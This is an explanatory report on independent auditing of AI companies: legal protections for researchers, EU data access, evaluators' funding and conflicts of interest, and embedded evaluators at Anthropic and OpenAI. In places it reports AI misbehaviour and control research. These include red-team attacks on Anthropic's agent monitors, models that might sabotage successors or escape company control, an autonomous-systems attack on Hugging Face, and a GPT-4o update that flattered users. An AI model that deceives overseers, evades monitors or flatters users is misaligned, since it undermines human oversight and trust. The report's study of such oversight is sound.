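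Some companies have used anti-hacking laws or civil suits to stop auditors from gathering data, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021). Nobody knows how many studies such legal threats have prevented, because researchers rarely publish their decisions not to start a project. At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI reported on, Harley Geiger asked for real examples of studies prevented this way, which would help advocates argue for legal protection.

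### Safe harbours, exemptions and an oversight board

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, asked AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. To support the second promise, disputes would be reviewed independently, or a trusted third party, such as a university, would choose who gets protected access. This promise matters more in daily work because automatic systems ban accounts that send many harmful prompts and can't distinguish red-teamers from criminals. But because the promises are voluntary, a company can withdraw them or decide that an embarrassing study was not in good faith.

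Reporting a flaw can be difficult even with legal protection. At the workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model that many other companies build into their products. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, proposed a "coordinated flaw disclosure" system. It would be modelled on the one for software vulnerabilities but add a way to decide whether something counts as a flaw.

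American law only partly protects researchers who audit AI systems. In 2020, in a case academics had brought, a federal court held that breaking a website's terms of service to study discrimination is not a crime under the main anti-hacking statute. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge people for good-faith security research, but its policy does not mention research on bias. In 2024, copyright officials refused to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from the ban on breaking digital locks. They reasoned that the researchers' problems came mostly from companies' terms and account bans, which a copyright exemption could not fix. Companies can still sue researchers for breach of contract.

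The computer scientist Deborah Raji, a co-author of *Actionable Auditing*, wanted government to play a larger role in AI audits. Under the plan Stanford HAI describes, a national system would collect reports of harm from AI to identify which products need an audit. An independent board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee their work. Certified auditors could then get data from companies through a regulator. Raji proposed the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, because it already had an incident database, a process for vetting auditors and powers to demand information.

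Certification would help a university without lawyers to spare, but it could exclude the students and journalists who have done some of the best outside audits. Raji conceded that the field had no agreed standard for a thorough audit, so a certification board would at first have had little basis for certifying auditors.

Congress has not enacted the plan. California has adopted a small part of the first element by requiring frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Europe has the closest match to the third element, access through a regulator.

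### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that these services must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. They must also pay for independent audits, and they choose the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. Article 40 adds a check by researchers the company does not choose.

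Public data, such as open posts, is the simpler case. Researchers, including those at non-profits, apply straight to the company under Article 40(12). For internal data they need Article 40(4), which works as follows:

1. The researcher applies through an EU website for the status of "vetted researcher", which covers one project and specified data. The application goes either to the regulator in the researcher's own country, called a Digital Services Coordinator, or to the one where the company has its EU base.
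2. If the researcher applies at home, that coordinator gives an opinion and forwards the application. The coordinator in the company's country always decides. For most of the large platforms this is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
3. If the answer is yes, the deciding coordinator sends the company a formal request that lists the data and the conditions of access, as the Dutch regulator ACM explains.
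4. The company can ask the coordinator to change the request if it does not hold the data, or if access would endanger its security or trade secrets.
5. The researcher does the study and publishes the results free of charge. The coordinator can end the access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions, according to a legal note on Mondaq.

Vetted researchers must belong to a university or another non-commercial research organisation. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists six further conditions. Researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and show that they can keep the data secure. They must also show that they need the data, that their project concerns systemic risk in the EU, and that they will publish their results. They don't have to be based in the EU. The conditions on independence are stricter than those most AI companies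 apply to the evaluators they invite.

The law never defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms exploit this by treating data as ready-made tables of anonymous totals, which are of little use to a researcher who wants to read moderation guidelines. Researchers have asked for much more, including the results of the experiments that platforms constantly run on their users, but they have to guess what a company holds. The information scientist Katrin Weller told a conference in September 2026 that the data catalogues companies must publish are still superficial, according to a summary of her talk in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

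### The first year of applications

The website opened on 28 October 2025. By 19 May 2026, coordinators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that, according to a Commission official, nobody had yet obtained any data. In mid-September 2026, Weller said that coordinators had still not approved any applications.

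Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) give a conflicting account in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, writing that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch announced only that it had sent a request, in the first week of the scheme. Weller's later statement makes it more likely that the request was still pending.

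Goanta and Iamnitchi's team, from two Dutch universities, applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for data on hidden influencer advertising, reports of bad content, and the internal rules for moderators. In February 2026, the Irish regulator rejected the application for failing five of the seven conditions. The researchers worked full-time at universities, but the documents they sent to prove it were in a language the regulator does not accept. They had also said too little about their independence, their security, their need for the data and what they would publish.

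The applicants were experienced, and two had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Their main conclusion is that Article 40 is a legal procedure rather than a research grant, so a university needs to involve its lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. They accept that strict safeguards are right for such sensitive data, but worry that confidential results may be impossible to publish in a peer-reviewed journal, which would remove academics' main reason for doing the work.

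The public-data route has worked somewhat better. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, and accepted binding promises from the shopping site AliExpress. Companies still disagree with researchers about which data counts as public, and each company has its own application process.

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because about 159 million people in the EU use its search function. The resulting obligations, including those under Article 40, apply from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine think researchers could then study how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources. It is less clear whether the designation covers conversations without a web search. They see an argument for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but neither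 the Commission nor a court has settled the point.

### Research by invitation at Meta

Before the 2020 US election, Meta invited outside academics to work with its own researchers to study the effects of Facebook and Instagram. The academics took no money from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the papers' content, though Meta could raise privacy and legal objections.

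The project produced experiments that no outsider could have run. In one, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the usual algorithmic feed with a chronological one for three months for users who had agreed to take part. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes hardly changed.

The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who published a critical assessment titled *Independence by permission* (2023). Wagner considered the research sound but did not want the arrangement to become a model. Meta's staff controlled the raw data and knew what else the company held, so the academics could only ask about data they knew existed, a limitation that editorial independence could not make up for.

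Bagchi and colleagues (2024) later used data from outside the project to show that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election while the experiment was running. The ranked feed in the comparison was therefore not the one users normally got. The experiment may have made the ordinary algorithm look less harmful than it was, although the finding does not show that a normal feed would have changed anyone's politics.

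Article 40 would shift some of this control from the company to a regulator. Under it, Meta could not choose a friendlier university or decline to repeat the study. But Article 40 gives vetted researchers access only to existing data, so they would still need the company's invitation to change what users see.

### What outsiders cannot observe

An audit of a public product cannot cover unreleased models, including those the company uses only internally. It also has the usual limits of black-box testing. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act does little about unreleased models, because it concerns services that are already in wide use. The EU AI Act deals with general-purpose models separately and has its own expert panel.

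Outsiders also struggle to estimate how common a harm is. Cheng and colleagues could measure how often a model gave flattering responses to their own examples, but they would need the companies' logs to measure how often people ask for that kind of advice. Volunteers can donate their conversations, but they may not be typical users.

The causes of a system's behaviour are harder still for outside auditors to establish. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. Any customer could see the flattery, and many complained. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. It also said that it had released the update although some of its testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". An outside auditor might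 have guessed that the ratings were a cause, but would have needed internal records or an interview with the testers to learn about their concerns.

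## Evidence on money, staff and influence

Readers of an audit can often find out who paid for the work, where the staff used to work and whose computers ran the tests, but they cannot see how the auditor reached a mild or harsh verdict. Such records show ties that create opportunities for influence, although they do not show that anyone slanted a particular report.

### Company money at universities

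In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla searched the CVs and web pages of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. More than half of the AI professors whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. Professors who publish their funding may not be typical, and the count gives a small old grant the same weight as a large current one. The study also predates the chatbots that auditors now test.

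*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences. The share with a company-affiliated author rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% ten years later. Those affiliations were printed on the first page, but many industry ties are not disclosed. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of the social media studies it examined in top journals had industry ties that should have been disclosed, such as earlier funding or employment, and most of those papers did not mention them. Some of the journals' reviewers and editors also had undisclosed ties. Social media research is a neighbouring field, so the share for AI auditing could be higher or lower.

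Academic research on evaluation often has mixed funding. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), for example, lists funding from American science and health agencies, several foundations and Stanford's own AI institute, and one of its authors holds a Microsoft fellowship. A university auditing a Microsoft model would have to decide whether that person could join the team, even though one author's fellowship hardly gives Microsoft control of the paper.

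A university can also have a financial interest itself. Stanford received shares in Google for licensing the patent on Google's search method to the company, and sold them for $336 million. Rules on conflicts of interest usually cover what a professor owns, so an auditing agreement should also require the university to disclose its investments and patents.

### Researchers who leave for companies

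In 2011, new PhDs in AI were as likely to go to universities as to companies. By 2020, nearly 70% went to companies, according to *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024). At the time of the brief, the average American computer science professor earned $113,000 a year, while research scientists at companies such as Meta earned $335,000. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that companies' hiring of AI faculty had grown eightfold since 2006.

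This flow leaves fewer academics who could audit a company. It also gives those who remain a reason to stay on good terms with a possible employer, and funding records won't show this incentive. Klyman left Stanford for a government job after finishing the brief, and later took the job at Google disclosed in the transparency index.

Some professors work for a university and an AI company at the same time. Yann LeCun kept his chair at New York University during his twelve years as a leading AI scientist at Meta. A professor on a company's payroll is not a third party when auditing that company, even if the report carries a university's name. Such a professor would be an equally poor choice to audit a competitor.

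### The gap in computing power

Klyman and colleagues wrote in December 2024 that companies had over 1,000 times more computing power than universities. The purchases they list show a similar ratio, with Princeton announcing that it would buy 300 Nvidia H100 chips in the same week that Meta announced 350,000. The gap depends heavily on which academics one counts, because Switzerland's national supercomputing centre had over 10,000 H100s for researchers, while a typical academic with any access had one to eight chips.

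Spending gives a newer but cruder comparison. In July 2025, Tech Policy Press put the top AI companies' capital spending at up to $100 billion, 2,500 times the price of Empire AI's $40 million machine in New York. That sum also pays for buildings and computers that serve customers, so the comparison overstates the gap in research computing.

A gap of this size prevents universities from training frontier models, but most auditors don't need to. They can test a commercial model on the company's own computers and pay for each token they use. Computing power matters more for studying a large open model's internal workings or repeating a test thousands of times to find rare failures. Auditors who cannot afford this often accept free use from the company, which can withdraw it.

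*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who decided what to test and how in twelve African evaluation projects, and who controlled the computers, data, money and model access. In some projects, African researchers supplied labour or data for a study that outsiders had designed. In others, they designed the study but needed somebody else's resources to run or continue it. Projects in which the researchers controlled only the design were at most partly independent.

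That result is partly true by definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to keep testing as part of independence. Their distinction between kinds of support is still useful. They treat a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource while it lasts, because the donor cannot take it back at will, whereas credits from a provider give the evaluator only partial control. By that measure, a university laboratory with a modest three-year grant would be in a stronger position than one with generous credits that the provider renews monthly.

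### What sponsorship does in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of how funding relates to findings. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by funder. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies, and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. If 60 of every 100 other studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

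The usual checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were more likely to have adequate blinding (patients or doctors did not know who was getting which treatment), but their conclusions matched their results less often. A regulator who checked only an AI auditor's test procedure might therefore miss bias in what the auditor chose to test or in how the report summarized the scores.

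The 34% figure from the Cochrane review of drug studies does not transfer to AI. Drug companies often design their own trials, choose the comparison treatment and decide what to publish, so a sponsored trial is more like a developer's internal evaluation than an outside audit. Many AI evaluators rely on donations from people who worry about AI risk. Those donors may prefer alarming findings, so the bias could run in the opposite direction. Researchers could measure any bias by collecting tests of the same models and comparing the conclusions by funding source, as the Cochrane review did for drugs.

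### Who pays the evaluation non-profits

When developers release a model, they publish a system card describing how they tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces all 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly in the rest, and some had received money from a developer they were helping to evaluate. Their funding came from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would produce. The study could include only the ties that evaluators and funders disclose.

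The leading evaluators take money from different sources. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, reports that 6% of its 2025 revenue came from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves and had carried out no paid evaluations, though its policy permits them if it discloses the payment. It also accepts free computing credits, which it discloses in the research that uses them.

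METR has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations that employees of frontier companies make or direct. Its funding comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, and it also has support from the British AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It uses free tokens from developers, in amounts it calls significant. By contrast, under its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks clients to pay the market rate, on the grounds that a mature profession charges for its work. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates.

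Each evaluator's funding policy leaves it dependent on someone. Apollo relies on repeat business from its clients. A government that distrusts Britain or the EU would worry about METR's public funding, and developers could stop supplying METR with tokens. Transluce received nearly a third of its revenue from people at a single company, well above the 10% or 15% at which other professions start to worry about relying on one client.

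Unlike clients, employees who make unrestricted gifts to an oversight body cannot choose its projects, and they may want it to be strict with their employer. But they may also own shares whose value would fall after a damaging report, and they can stop giving. The policy does not give the number of donors, although fifty small ones would have much less influence than one large one. It also defines a "developer employee" as someone who worked for a developer when they donated, so the 32% would not include someone who left Anthropic with a large shareholding and gave money a month later.

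Transluce's figures are still more informative than what most university laboratories publish about their funders. Readers can use them to compare how much Transluce depends on two rival companies, which they could not do with only a list of donors' names.

### What AEF-1 requires

According to Adan and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires that evaluators have enough access to the model (at least open-ended queries), enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time. They must also control the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.

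Several provisions deal with conflicts of interest. The developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and must disclose potential conflicts in the evaluation, including any shares in the evaluator that the developer or its competitors hold. One item on a checklist is whether anyone on the team also works for the developer or a direct competitor. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions.

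The founding members of the Forum were mostly evaluators, so the people who wrote the standard also have to follow it. This is common in young professions and probably made the standard more practical, but it also gave them little reason to write rules their own staff would fail to meet.

### Bak-Coleman's criticisms and the evaluators' reply

Bak-Coleman argues that the AEF-1 standard has gaps that other fields closed long ago. Most of the standard's 39 references are to work on AI, and about a third are to its authors' own publications. Its checklist covers only current employment, while the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

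Bak-Coleman gives three examples of ties that this question misses. In the first, one of the evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for this, so METR does not appear to have hidden it, but the example does show that the checklist's question is too narrow. Disclosure does not remove the evaluator's incentive to please Anthropic, so it would be safer to take such a person off the team.

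The second example is Luke Hewitt, a researcher who consulted for OpenAI, is listed as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating the same model. Transluce's current policy would not necessarily have prevented this. It requires staff to report potential conflicts, but its minimum rule for excluding someone covers only people who work for the developer or have a significant financial interest in it, so it does not cover a finished consulting job.

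The third case is the economist Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI in 2025 and joined METR, where the staff page still lists him. In May 2026, METR credited him in a report that evaluated OpenAI, and Bak-Coleman says the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his old job. This seems the strongest of the three cases, because METR promises to disclose any conflict it has not mitigated and a reader would want to know about this one. It is also the most ordinary kind of tie, since an evaluator that never hired from frontier companies would have trouble finding people who understand those companies.

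Another gap is that AEF-1 bars control by the company under evaluation but does not expressly bar control by a competitor, which might profit from a harsh report. Anthropic invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that it is unclear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines. A member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the relevant recommendations.

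The objection about donors is harder to settle. AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies. In an earlier post, Bak-Coleman describes the same people investing in the companies, funding the charities that support evaluators, and moving between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether anyone would accept a critic of an oil company who had similar ties. The analogy is effective as a test of public trust, which is how it is meant, but it is weaker as evidence of bias. Several of the ties run through foundations or former employees, and each additional step makes it less likely that a donor's interest influences the person who scores a test.

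Some people who think fears about AI are exaggerated distrust the evaluators, and so do some who share those fears. Bak-Coleman calls the claim that AI is about to destroy humanity a crank one. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, by an author from ControlAI, a campaign group that considers extinction a real danger, also argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies. It adds that evaluations relieve companies of the burden of proving their systems safe.

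People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman's first post by pointing to AEF-1. The evaluators' own policies provide further safeguards. METR refuses company money and tells its staff to ask whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. This question is broader than anything on the AEF-1 checklist. Transluce owns no shares in developers and publishes the percentages that its critics quote. But in both organisations, colleagues of the person with the conflict decide what to do about it.

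The Forum could quickly close the gap on employment by copying the 48-month rule and adding a question about job offers. Disclosure would not resolve the hope of future access, because every evaluator that works by invitation would have to declare the same hope in every report, and readers would learn nothing from it. Addressing that hope would require changing who grants access.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

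A company has reason to pay for influence over an auditor only if a bad report has consequences for the company. Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for such consequences in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026). The Belfer Center is a research institute at Harvard, so the paper is an academic audit of the evaluation system. The researchers collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

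The researchers classed a minority of the findings, 211, as adverse, meaning that they concerned an identifiable model or developer and might amount to a safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. The researchers then searched for a response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if it was specific and proportionate, and if the company had publicly documented it and credited the finding.

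There was no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Governments did little more, with the researchers finding some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings and binding action in only one case.

The 86% is an upper limit on how often companies did nothing, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw counts as unresponsive. The British and American government testers' work before releases shows that companies do fix flaws quietly. They have reasons to keep quiet, since a public explanation may help attackers or invite a lawsuit. To have acted on half of the 179 findings, companies would need to have quietly fixed 65 of the 154 counted as unresponsive, or about 42%. That is possible, but outsiders cannot check it.

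Whether a response is "proportionate" is also a matter of judgement. Casper has long advocated deeper access for auditors, and the study recommends formal duties to respond and follow up, like those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, but the counting rule is clear enough for a sceptic to redo the work. The low rate suggests that independent evaluators can often publish whatever they like without doing a company much harm. It does not suggest that evaluators were lenient with companies, because they had published all 179 findings.

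### A pooled assessment fund

Lawmakers have so far mostly let companies choose their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as requiring large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance.

Tech Policy Press proposes a fund that would select and pay the assessors. Frontier companies would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million each by the proposal's estimate. At Brundage and colleagues' estimated prices, $50 million would pay for more than 80 audits at the lowest assurance level. The Frontier Model Forum would provide the initial money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would rotate assessors after a set period, and companies that retaliated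 against them would face penalties.

The fund would free assessors from depending on any one company, but it would still need contributions from all of them. If three companies paid $50 million each and one left in anger, the fund would lose a third of its budget. Its managers might start to avoid assessors whom a big contributor dislikes, which would recreate the dependence on companies at the level of the fund. Either a legal duty to pay or a reserve large enough to cover several years of audits would remove most of this pressure. Universities could make it easier to rotate assessors by adding to the small number of organisations that can do audits.

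The fund would need a right of access as well as money. Without that right, a company could give the university assigned to audit it access to nothing more than the public chatbot.

### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create an Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse, a federal body that would accredit auditing firms, oversee them directly and assign them to audits. Fees from companies that opt in would fund the system. Because it would accredit the firms, the clearinghouse could revoke a firm's licence to audit for writing dishonest reports, which a private fund cannot do.

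This arrangement would create a new dependence on the American government. In its memo, the Federation argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and more exposed to partisan influence. It therefore wants the agency to supervise private auditors rather than do the testing itself. That puts some distance between politicians and the test results, but whoever controls the clearinghouse could still change the list of accredited auditors. Because the fees are opt-in, the companies with the most to hide might also stay out unless customers, insurers or state laws required an accredited audit.

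A Chinese or European government would have no reason to accept a list of auditors drawn up in Washington. Several countries could each accredit auditors and recognise one another's lists, or agree on a body to accredit them that none of the countries controls.

### Public computing power

Governments could reduce academics' dependence on company credits by giving them their own computers. Klyman and colleagues pointed to the National AI Research Resource, an American pilot led by the National Science Foundation, and to the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish it in law. By their figures, federal agencies spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research in 2021, while the global industry invested over $340 billion.

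Public computers would help academics most with developing test methods and studying open models, which they can copy and take apart. They would not make companies hand over closed models. Academics would also depend on a yearly government budget instead of a company's computing credits, and a government that disliked an audit could cut the laboratory's allocation. Public computers are not always free of company influence either, since Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all contributed to the American pilot. A panel of scientists that awards computing time for several years at once, as panels do for large telescopes and particle accelerators, would protect auditors better than a grant that officials renew each year.

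### Cooling-off periods

Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and the organisations that audit them. Universities and evaluation organisations can leave anyone who recently worked for a company off the team that audits it. It is harder to stop an evaluator from joining a company soon after auditing it. Many frontier developers and evaluators are in California, where the law voids most contracts that prevent people from taking a job.

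American law addresses a similar problem in financial auditing by disqualifying the audit firm rather than the employee who changes jobs. An accounting firm may not audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for that firm during the previous year. A similar rule for AI would let an evaluator take a job at the company they had evaluated, but the company would then need a new auditor. Since there are few auditors available, the company might hesitate to make the offer.

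A doctoral student who audits a company and must then wait a year before taking a job there also gives up a salary perhaps three times a professor's. If someone else pays for that year, the auditor comes to depend on them too. Otherwise, the work attracts mainly people who can afford to wait. A university could reduce the cost by creating permanent posts for auditors, so that a job at the audited company is no longer the obvious next step.

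## Case reports of outside evaluators inside AI companies

In 2026, some evaluators began spending months inside the company they were judging, which makes job offers and free computing credits a bigger temptation. Before then, outsiders mostly tested a model under contract shortly before its release. OpenAI has arranged such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups used their own methods to test, among other things, how long the model could work alone, whether it deceived its overseers, and how much it could help with laboratory work or cyberattacks. OpenAI used the results to supplement its own tests.

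METR, one of the outside testers, did not at first consider itself an auditor. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Participating companies gave METR more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what non-public information METR could publish. METR assessed companies rather than single models, and it plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a new model is due.

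In March 2026, METR announced that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, it announced a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

### Amodei's proposal and the open letter

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a nearly finished model come too late. Long before its public release, a model could sabotage its successor or start running on the company's own computers outside the company's control. The danger also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to warnings, and outsiders can't learn either by sending prompts. Apollo's example is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's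 autonomous systems, which arose well before outsiders usually test a model. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit if companies accepted this argument, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models and proposed placing outside evaluators inside them to verify that they did. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access like that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko reports that Anthropic would keep the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access".

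Verifying a slowdown is much harder than testing a model because the evaluators would have to know about every large training run. Brundage and colleagues expect only audits at AAL-3 or above to provide that knowledge.

On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, which sets five minimum conditions for such work:

1. Evaluators must be independent. AI companies must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on the findings.
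2. Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators must be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject to limited redactions, and to speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies must not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, for example with lawsuits, and evaluators need funding that would survive a dispute.
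5. Evaluators must have the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton of Toronto, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, and staff of METR and Transluce, two organizations likely to get the work. The Forum also asked companies to open up to other independent researchers, and did not present embedding as a replacement for this wider access.

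### The audit clause of the White House accord

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, companies also promised the American government that they would partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The signatories have until 31 December to hire one.

The words "or evaluators" make the clause easier to satisfy, because an evaluation does not have to end in a judgement. A company can also meet a hiring deadline long before anyone publishes a finding. Transluce's first assignment at OpenAI, for example, starts in early December 2026 and ends six weeks later, in January 2027.

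OpenAI presents its programme as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and much stronger promise. The accord and Altman's promise are both voluntary, but a signatory to the accord at least has a date by which outsiders can check whether it has hired someone.

### The dispute over publication

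Anthropic and OpenAI privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two anonymous sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed their "editorial independence". The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to their rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one company at a time.

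These fears are reasonable, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless both agreed to work with METR, so any ban on working for rivals cannot apply to whole organisations.

Another source, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information about a model's risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial secrets. This overlap makes redaction difficult even if both sides act in good faith. For example, if a company has found a way for AI to speed up its research, a description that helps a regulator judge the danger would also help a competitor copy the method.

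### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in the company's offices and on its equipment. Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that it cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence and should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. It also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and Accenture, a consulting firm, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

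A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of those two organisations' agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
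|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Assess risks and publish the results | Find out whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone could detect it | Review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception |
| Size | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
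| Limits on publication | Redactions, but no veto | Redactions; extra conditions for information from staff | Redactions; no results on internal-only models |

METR's work at OpenAI is also narrower than its work at Anthropic. In the first phase, METR will look for misaligned behaviour, which the developers did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but problems in other runs are outside the assignment.

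Goodfire's assignment hardly counts as an audit. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training, though it also plans to publish what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, and cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do excellent research, but given OpenAI's reported recent interest in buying it, a regulator would want another opinion on whether OpenAI was safe.

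Both companies chose their evaluators. Each member of Transluce's team also needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary, but it also lets OpenAI keep out a particular critic.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which supplies computing power, devices and a temporary workspace. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a useful safeguard because outsiders could then tell whether a clean result came from an incomplete evaluation.

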